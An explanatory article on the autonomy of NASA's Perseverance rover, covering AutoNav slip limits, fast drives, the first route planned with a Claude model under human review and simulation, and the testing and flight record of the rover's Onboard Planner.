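When no path passes the rover's checks, the rover stops and raises an error. The flight software then rejects further driving commands until the error is cleared. Verma and colleagues call this a common and helpful way for an autonomous drive to end.

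### How drivers loosen a slip limit

Visual Odometry can reveal sand that AutoNav missed, but only after the wheels have started to slip in it. Drivers normally allow up to 60% slip. On sol 548, Perseverance set out on a 200-metre drive and stopped after 20 metres, with 65.5% slip on a sandy ripple. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip.

One front wheel was already at the ripple's crest, so on sol 551 the drivers raised the slip limit to 90% and tried again. The rover stopped again because its slip had averaged 78% over a metre and a half, exceeding a separate limit on average slip. The other front wheel was now close to the crest too, so the drivers chose to continue instead of backing away. On sol 555 they raised all the slip limits. The rover crossed the ripple, with slip peaking at 78%, and drove 237 metres that day.

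The slip check can fail because Visual Odometry needs features to compare. In late 2024, near the top of the crater rim, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground with so few features that Visual Odometry failed 34 times. These failures stopped the rover on two sols and made up 42% of all Visual Odometry failures in the mission up to sol 1710. On sol 1347, the drivers turned off the usual limit on failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres.

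This was riskier than the usual rule, since the rover might have spun its wheels for some distance before anything stopped it. The drivers accepted the risk because the ground had proved firm and because, according to its design specification, the rover can free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. They replaced the usual limit with a looser one based on what the hardware could withstand, which is much safer than driving with no limit.

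At Midtoya, Perseverance's wheel slip exceeded 94% on slopes of around 20°, and the scientists chose to go elsewhere.

### Five kilometres in 31 sols

The best demonstration of AutoNav came in March and April 2022, when the team wanted to reach the ancient river delta in Jezero as fast as possible. Rankin and colleagues report that Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 24 drives over 31 sols, using AutoNav for 94.8% of the distance. No earlier rover had covered 2 kilometres in 31 sols.

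The team made this possible partly by choosing easy ground. The delta was 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line, across a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops called Seitah. AutoNav's cautious checks would have found few acceptable paths there, and planners expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many sols. They instead sent it 4.8 kilometres around the edge, at 200 metres or more a sol.

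Of the 24 drives, 22 continued until their time ran out. The other two stopped early, for very different reasons.

On sol 385, Perseverance had to pass between two craters, each with a keep-out zone around its rim. A rover's estimate of its own position gets worse as it drives, and AutoNav allows for this by staying further away from every zone. For example, if the gap between two zones were 20 metres wide and the rover's position were uncertain by 5 metres, it would have a 10-metre corridor. If the uncertainty reached 10 metres, there would be no corridor. Perseverance had driven 470 metres since the plan began, and it could no longer find a path that was certain to miss both zones. As the drivers had expected, it stopped after 14 metres. They used new pictures to correct the rover's position estimate, and it drove 245 metres the next sol.

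On sol 390, a bug in the flight software restarted the computer in the middle of a drive. Verma and colleagues trace it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in a particular order. The rover was unharmed but didn't drive again for four sols, because the restart had erased information it needed.

The rover lost the rest of one afternoon's drive to the safety check and four sols to an ordinary software bug. Two stops are too few to generalise from, but they are a reason not to assume that cautious limits cause most of the lost time.

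### What "without human review" means

The traverse ended with a record drive of 699.9 metres over sols 407 to 409, which Verma and colleagues describe as done without human review. People still worked on the drive every day, but the team's shifts were out of step with the Martian day, so the drivers had to plan each sol without knowing where the previous one had left the rover.

They solved this by resending the list of waypoints with new ones added at the end. The rover stored the number of the leg it was on, so it could skip the finished legs and continue from wherever it was. When the drivers planned sol 409, they had seen the results of sol 407 but not those of sol 408.

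The rover can't drive like this indefinitely, because the uncertainty about its position, which closed the corridor on sol 385, keeps growing. Until 2026, people had to reset that uncertainty by matching the rover's pictures to orbital maps. Perseverance can now do the matching itself, on a fast commercial processor originally used for the Ingenuity helicopter.

That processor has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory. A wrong position could be more dangerous than an uncertain one, because AutoNav would treat it as correct and steer around keep-out zones in the wrong places. The rover therefore repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In a test on sol 1762, the first run failed and the next two matched. Repetition is a good defence against random memory errors, but it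 would not catch an error if the program matched the pictures to the same wrong part of the map each time.

Perseverance's longest drive in a single sol is 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, including 403 metres in full avoidance. Verma reports that the odometer had reached 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, just past Opportunity's record of 45.16. Maimone and colleagues count the distance that the rover commanded its wheels to drive, which exceeds the distance covered whenever the wheels slip. This may explain why they give a total of over 42 kilometres by December 2025, while JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) has the rover reaching 42.195 kilometres only in June 2026.

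### Waypoints from a generative model

AutoNav has been planning short stretches of path for years. On the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, a generative model placed the waypoints for the first time. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the work, which JPL did with the AI company Anthropic, using its Claude models. These vision-language models accept pictures as well as text.

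The model used orbital images and slope maps to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and then to produce a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

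Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

JPL's summary says the model created the route without input from human route planners. That can only apply to the draft, because Anthropic reports that the drivers reviewed it and made minor changes. In one place the route ran along a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images, which the model hadn't received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely.

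The correction was small, but it concerned soft sand, the hazard that AutoNav handles worst. If the model puts a waypoint behind a boulder, AutoNav should detect the boulder and drive around it. But if the model routes the rover onto soft sand, the height map may show no hazard, and the slip limit will stop the rover only once it is in the sand. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and was never freed.

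The number of simulated variables is hard to interpret. A simulation can show that the commands are valid and that the rover should stay within its limits on the mapped ground, but it can't include rocks missing from the map. A rock 40 centimetres across may cover a single pixel in an orbital picture. Neither account reports which simulation results would have led the engineers to reject the route.

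### Which protections stayed on

JPL doesn't list the onboard protections for these drives, but its animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover comparing several possible paths across a height map, so AutoNav was choosing a path that day.

Maimone and colleagues' figures suggest that full avoidance was on for both drives. Up to sol 1710, the day after the second drive, the most that Perseverance had driven in one sol was 93 metres in unguarded mode and 39 metres in guarded mode. Equalling both records on the same day would have taken it only 132 metres. So it almost certainly drove at least 78 of the 210 metres on 8 December and 114 of the 246 metres on 10 December in full avoidance, and probably much more.

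The flight software also checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second whenever the rover drives. Nothing in either account suggests that the drivers turned off the limits on tilt, suspension or slip. It is less clear who drew the keep-out zones. If people drew them as usual, the zones would have guarded against a mistake by the model near known sand. If the drivers relied on the model to recognise the sand, the zones would have missed any sand that the model missed when it planned the route.

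AutoNav and the generative model therefore faced checks at different times:

| | AutoNav | Generative model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it runs | On the rover | On Earth |
| What it chooses | The path over the next few metres | Waypoints for the whole drive |
| What it works from | Stereo pictures of the ground just ahead | Orbital pictures and slope maps |
| Main checks | Collision check before each movement, with tilt and slip limits during it | Simulation and human review before uplink |
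| If a check fails | The rover takes another path or stops | People change the route |

Reviewing a plan before sending it suits a generative model because the drivers don't have to predict how the model will behave. They can compare the finished waypoints with other images and move any they dislike. They can't review AutoNav's choices this way because AutoNav makes them from images that haven't reached Earth, so its safeguards have to work on the rover and within seconds.

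Once the rover sets off, the generative model can't respond to anything. If a waypoint turns out to be badly placed, only AutoNav and the flight software can react. The review on Earth would have to be much stricter if the rover followed the model's route in unguarded mode.

### What two successful drives can show

The two drives show that the model can read the maps, write commands that the rover accepts and produce a route that the rover can follow. Human reviewers improved the route before the rover received it.

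Two successful drives are very little evidence of how often the model would go wrong. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 78%, and the team would need 29 successful drives in a row to bring that bound below 10%.

Routes planned by people usually succeed too. By October 2022, Perseverance had successfully completed 148 of its 163 attempted drives, or 91%. At that rate, two drives in a row would succeed 82% of the time, so the model's two successes can't show whether it is better or worse than a human driver.

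A successful drive is weak evidence that the model planned the route well, because the drivers had corrected the route and AutoNav could steer around some of the remaining errors. A better test would be to have the model plan many past drives from the maps available at the time. Drivers who didn't know which routes came from the model could then mark the waypoints they would move. This test would need none of the rover's time, and it could also check the engineers' estimate, reported by Anthropic, that the model will halve route-planning time.

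In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was exploring generative systems to propose how to steer AutoNav along the many legs of a long route. The word "exploring" suggests that this was not yet routine. As she describes it, AutoNav would still choose the path between waypoints, and ACE would still check it.

The ripple from sol 548 would be a good test case for a trial on past drives. Human planners sent the rover across it because the rover had crossed there before, and a model with the same records might well have done the same.

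## Perseverance: testing a planner that can rearrange the rover's day

Until 5 October 2023, operators on Earth set a start time for every drive, measurement and nap in Perseverance's uplink plan. Since then, a program on the rover called the Onboard Planner has set those times and changed them during the sol. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the planner's purpose as reducing wasted time and energy. AutoNav makes choices within a drive, but the planner can reschedule the drive and most of the sol's other work, so engineers had to test its effect on the whole rover.

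Under the old method, operators had to predict how long each activity would take and how cold the motors would be. If one activity ran long, it could cancel the next. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that operators allowed enough time to keep this to fewer than one plan in 100. As a result, Curiosity's activities ended more than 20% early on average, or 28% early according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024). The rover then waited for the next fixed start time, often using energy just to stay awake.

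### Windows instead of start times

The team now sends a list of up to 100 activities. Each has a window of allowed times, a priority, and the power, heating and equipment it needs. Operators can make one activity depend on another, so that post-drive pictures can't come before the drive. They also limit how far the battery may run down. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes two programs that divide the work on the rover.

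The scheduler goes through the activities in order of priority. For each one, it finds the times that meet the operators' conditions, then checks whether it can fit in the necessary heating and keep the rover awake. If it can, it adds the activity to the schedule. Motors and instruments have to reach a safe temperature before the rover uses them, and the rover drains its battery whenever it is awake.

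The plan controller starts and stops the activities. It runs about once a second and can move a start time without calculating a new schedule, so the next activity can start sooner if the previous one ends early, or later if it runs late. If the delay grows too long, the controller rejects the waiting activity and the scheduler tries to fit it in elsewhere. The scheduler also runs again when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, when the rover wakes, and about once an hour while the rover is awake.

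*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) compares the first version of the planner to an accordion, because activities could stretch, shrink or shift but stayed in the same order. The second version can also reorder activities and add optional ones if time and energy allow. According to JPL, the last capabilities the mission wanted came online by May 2024. The team assured scientists that "YOU control the content (as always)" and that the planner would adjust only the timing.

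### When a drive runs late

Suppose Perseverance has to photograph its surroundings after a drive. The pictures should take 20 minutes, and the scheduler has placed them at 13:30. Their cutoff, when they have to stop, is 14:30, so they can start no later than 14:10. (These times are made up.)

| The drive ends at | What the planner does |
| --- | --- |
| 13:10 | Pulls the pictures forward to 13:10, so the rover can sleep 20 minutes sooner |
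| 13:50 | Delays the pictures to 13:50, and they finish at 14:10 |
| 14:15 | Leaves the pictures out, because only 15 minutes remain before the cutoff |

If the pictures start at 14:05 and take half an hour instead of 20 minutes, the planner stops them at 14:30 and runs a cleanup sequence.

The late drive can also affect activities that follow the pictures, such as a weather measurement. If operators have told the planner to wait until the pictures have finished, it can't schedule the measurement once it has dropped the pictures. If the condition is that the pictures have either finished or not been scheduled, the measurement can go ahead. Parjan and Gaines describe tests of both conditions on a chain of four activities.

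Operators can presumably use dependencies to keep arm work out of the gap between AEGIS's choice of a rock and the laser shot.

A tighter schedule has less slack to absorb delays. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes a case where taking pictures could delay the drive that follows past its latest allowed start time. Under the old method, a gap between the two fixed times protected the drive. With the planner, operators can give the pictures an earlier cutoff that leaves time for the cleanup, so the rover still drives, though it may take a few less pictures.

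### Simpler software, less to test

The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and handles about 90 software tasks, so the planner couldn't use much computing time. The developers also estimated how much work it would take to verify different algorithms, and gave up some efficiency to keep the design simple.

The scheduler doesn't backtrack, meaning that once it has placed an activity, it doesn't move it to make room for another in the same schedule. Suppose two one-hour activities can't overlap. The more important one can run at any time between 12:00 and 14:00, while the other has to run between 12:00 and 13:00. If the scheduler puts the more important one at 12:00, the other no longer fits. A backtracking scheduler would move the more important one to 13:00 and fit in both. Operators can get the same result by giving the less flexible activity a higher priority, but they have to notice the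 problem first.

Perseverance's scheduler does not revisit its choices, mainly to save computing time, but this also makes the software easier to check. Ten activities have about 3.6 million possible orders, and a scheduler that could revisit its choices might try many of them. Perseverance's scheduler considers the activities in one known order, so engineers can trace why it left one out.

The developers proved that the scheduler can't run forever, because each part of its algorithm has a limit on the work it can do for a given input. They also found that the largest term in that limit grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number multiplies that term by eight. The scheduler therefore considers only part of a long list at once and adds more activities as it completes others.

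The proof doesn't show that the schedule will be good or that the planner will produce it quickly. Engineers had to measure the speed separately. They aimed for less than 30 seconds, and Gaines reports an average of 6 seconds over more than 6,500 scheduling cycles on Mars.

**A table for heating times.** To have a motor warm by 9:15, the rover needs to know when to turn on its heater. But the heating time depends on how cold the motor is at the start, which depends on the time of day. A root-finding routine would guess a start time, calculate when the motor would be warm, and keep adjusting the guess. The developers replaced such a routine with a table they could read in reverse. With made-up values, it might look like this:

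| Heater on | Heating time | Motor ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00 | 60 minutes | 9:00 |
| 8:30 | 45 minutes | 9:15 |
| 9:00 | 30 minutes | 9:30 |

The planner looks up 9:15 in the last column and turns the heater on at 8:30. The lookup always finishes and takes the same amount of time. It is less precise because the planner treats the temperature as constant within intervals of 10 or 15 minutes. The controller then checks the real temperature and can extend the heating if the motor is colder than expected.

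The rover keeps working while the scheduler calculates, so a new schedule mustn't start any activity before the schedule is ready. The planner prevents this with a fixed "commit window", a short period in which it can't place new activities. If the window lasted 60 seconds and the calculation took 6, the rover could lose 54 seconds. The developers built a model to predict the calculation time, which would have let the planner adjust the window, but they left this feature out because the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing. The controller recovers some of the lost time anyway by pulling activities forward when the scheduler finishes early.

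The team made similar decisions later. Waldram lists several features that are in the flight software but that the mission doesn't plan to turn on. One is "switch groups", which would let the rover choose between less demanding and more demanding versions of an activity. The features would not have helped operators enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing them for use.

### What the planner cannot override

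The planner's commands go through the same protections as commands from people. It starts activities by calling command sequences, as the old method did, and the rover still checks whether two activities conflict. Separate monitors track power draw, temperatures and battery charge.

The planner can't move the relay passes. Its sleep requests go through the same software that handles sleep commands from Earth. That software checks that the rover won't sleep through a pass, so a bad schedule might waste an afternoon but shouldn't interrupt communication.

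A planning error can still do harm despite these protections. Each command might be safe by itself while the schedule as a whole drains the battery or omits the sol's most important measurement. The battery monitors should detect the drain, but they wouldn't detect the missing measurement.

### More possible days than anyone can test

With fixed start times, engineers could check one intended schedule. The planner calculates a new one about 16 times a sol on average, and between 5 and 55 times on the sols described in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025). If each calculation had only two possible results, 16 calculations could produce 65,536 different schedules. The real results depend on temperatures, battery charge and how long each activity takes, which all vary continuously.

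The planner also works with the software for heating, sleep, communication, battery estimates and fault protection. A mistake in how it exchanges information with any of them could cause trouble even if the scheduler itself worked perfectly.

Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, points out that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that none remain. A mathematical proof depends on an exact description of the software and its requirements, and that description may be wrong. Searching every possible case often takes too much computing. Engineers checked the planner with a combination of code reviews, automatic code analysis and many tests.

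### Tests from functions to full sols

The test campaign began in October 2021. Most tests were functional, and each checked one ability, such as waking the rover or sharing heat between two activities. To test the limit on how many activities the scheduler considers, for example, engineers set the limit to 10, gave the scheduler 20 activities and checked that it added more only as it started the earlier ones.

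The team also converted real plans from Perseverance's first 600 sols for use with the planner, including some from the fast drive to the delta in 2022. These plans came with records of actual temperatures, battery charge and activity times. The team had considered formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have run many simulations with randomly varied conditions, but dropped the idea because they had the real data.

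That saved a lot of work, but real plans cover only situations that have already come up. The plans that Parjan and Gaines describe come from sols 100 to 600, about three-quarters of a Martian year, so they miss part of the seasonal temperature range. Engineers filled some of the gap by feeding the software false temperature readings. Random variation might still have found awkward combinations that nobody thought to try.

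Most tests ran on a workstation that simulated the rover's hardware six to eight times faster than real time. Engineers used a testbed with real rover computers when timing or heating had to match the rover more closely, and the full Vehicle System Testbed for whole activities. Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements, and 57 problems found. Reich and Chien later reported 35 groups, 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidelines passed, and 59 problem reports. The two requirement counts probably cover different sets, since the later one is lower.

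Several of the most serious problems involved heating. Engineers fixed some problems in the software and handled others with new flight rules.

The team then moved to tests of the whole system:

| Date | Where | What the team tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Vehicle System Testbed | Remote observations under the planner's control |
| November 2022 | Vehicle System Testbed | A fuller planning cycle and the planner's first drive, using AutoNav |
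| May to July 2023 | Mars, first trial | About 30 minutes of dummy activities, with some starting early or late and some running too long |
| May to July 2023 | Mars, second trial | Dummy activities combined with relay passes, sleep and heating |
| May to July 2023 | Mars, third trial | A full sol of real science and engineering work |
| August 2023 | Vehicle System Testbed | A readiness test with normal staffing, tools and deadlines |

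As with AEGIS on Curiosity, the new software had more control in each successive trial. The dummy activities in the first two trials moved no mechanisms, so a bad schedule would have done little damage. Three trials were too few to reveal rare faults, but they could show whether the real rover behaved as it had in simulation.

In the readiness test, operators planned one sol, ran it on the testbed and used the results to plan the next. They met every objective except continuing heating from one plan into the next, which Waldram lists as only partly successful without saying what went wrong.

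People also had to learn to write plans without fixed times. More than 150 staff took a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner joined the daily team to check plans and explain what the rover had done.

### Two years in control

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling cycles and 11,864 activities that the team requested. Chien reports that no anomaly had forced the mission back to the old method. In a 2026 talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien extends the record to December 2025, with over 400 plans and 700 sols. The mission did use the old method during a solar conjunction, when Mars passes behind the Sun, and for a software update.

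These figures come from the people who developed and run the planner. The lack of a forced return is also a lenient test, because the team had good reason to work around smaller faults. Going back would have meant keeping two sets of tools and procedures, which it wanted to avoid.

Waldram counts 25 incident reports related to the new planning system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Most concerned problems that people caught on Earth. Six involved activities that failed. He attributes more than half of those six to errors in the heating information, which new scripts produced and people had to review by hand, so better scheduling code wouldn't have prevented them.

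Gaines reports five incidents involving flaws in the planner's own flight software during its first year. Two led to lost activities, one because the planner failed to schedule an activity and the other because the rover rejected a whole plan. The planner has about 45,000 lines of code, or roughly one known flaw per 9,000 lines. Chien's 2022 paper gives about one remaining defect per 10,000 lines for the Space Shuttle's very heavily tested software. The comparison is rough, because an incident isn't the same as a defect and the planner may have undiscovered flaws.

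### How much more the rover gets done

By Gaines's count, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting at sol 1319, 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the other activities.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026) cites a paper on the planner that reports a larger gain, more than 10% in science productivity. The two percentages probably measure different things. A rover that finishes its work with more charge in the battery can also avoid spending a sol recharging, and a count of optional activities wouldn't include that benefit.

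More precise heating has improved some measurements as well. SHERLOC, the ultraviolet instrument on the arm, works best within a narrow temperature range, and operators using the old method often overheated it to make sure it was warm enough. The planner can start heating later on a warm day. But Waldram also says SHERLOC allows little flexibility in its heating, so operators are less able to let the planner reschedule SHERLOC's work.

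The rover can't use all the energy it saves. In the first months, about 20% of the savings went to waste because the battery was too full to store them. The planner also sometimes keeps the rover awake to stop the battery from charging past its limit, which can drain more energy than discarding the excess would. Waldram suggests predicting power more accurately, adding more optional activities and letting the battery run lower.
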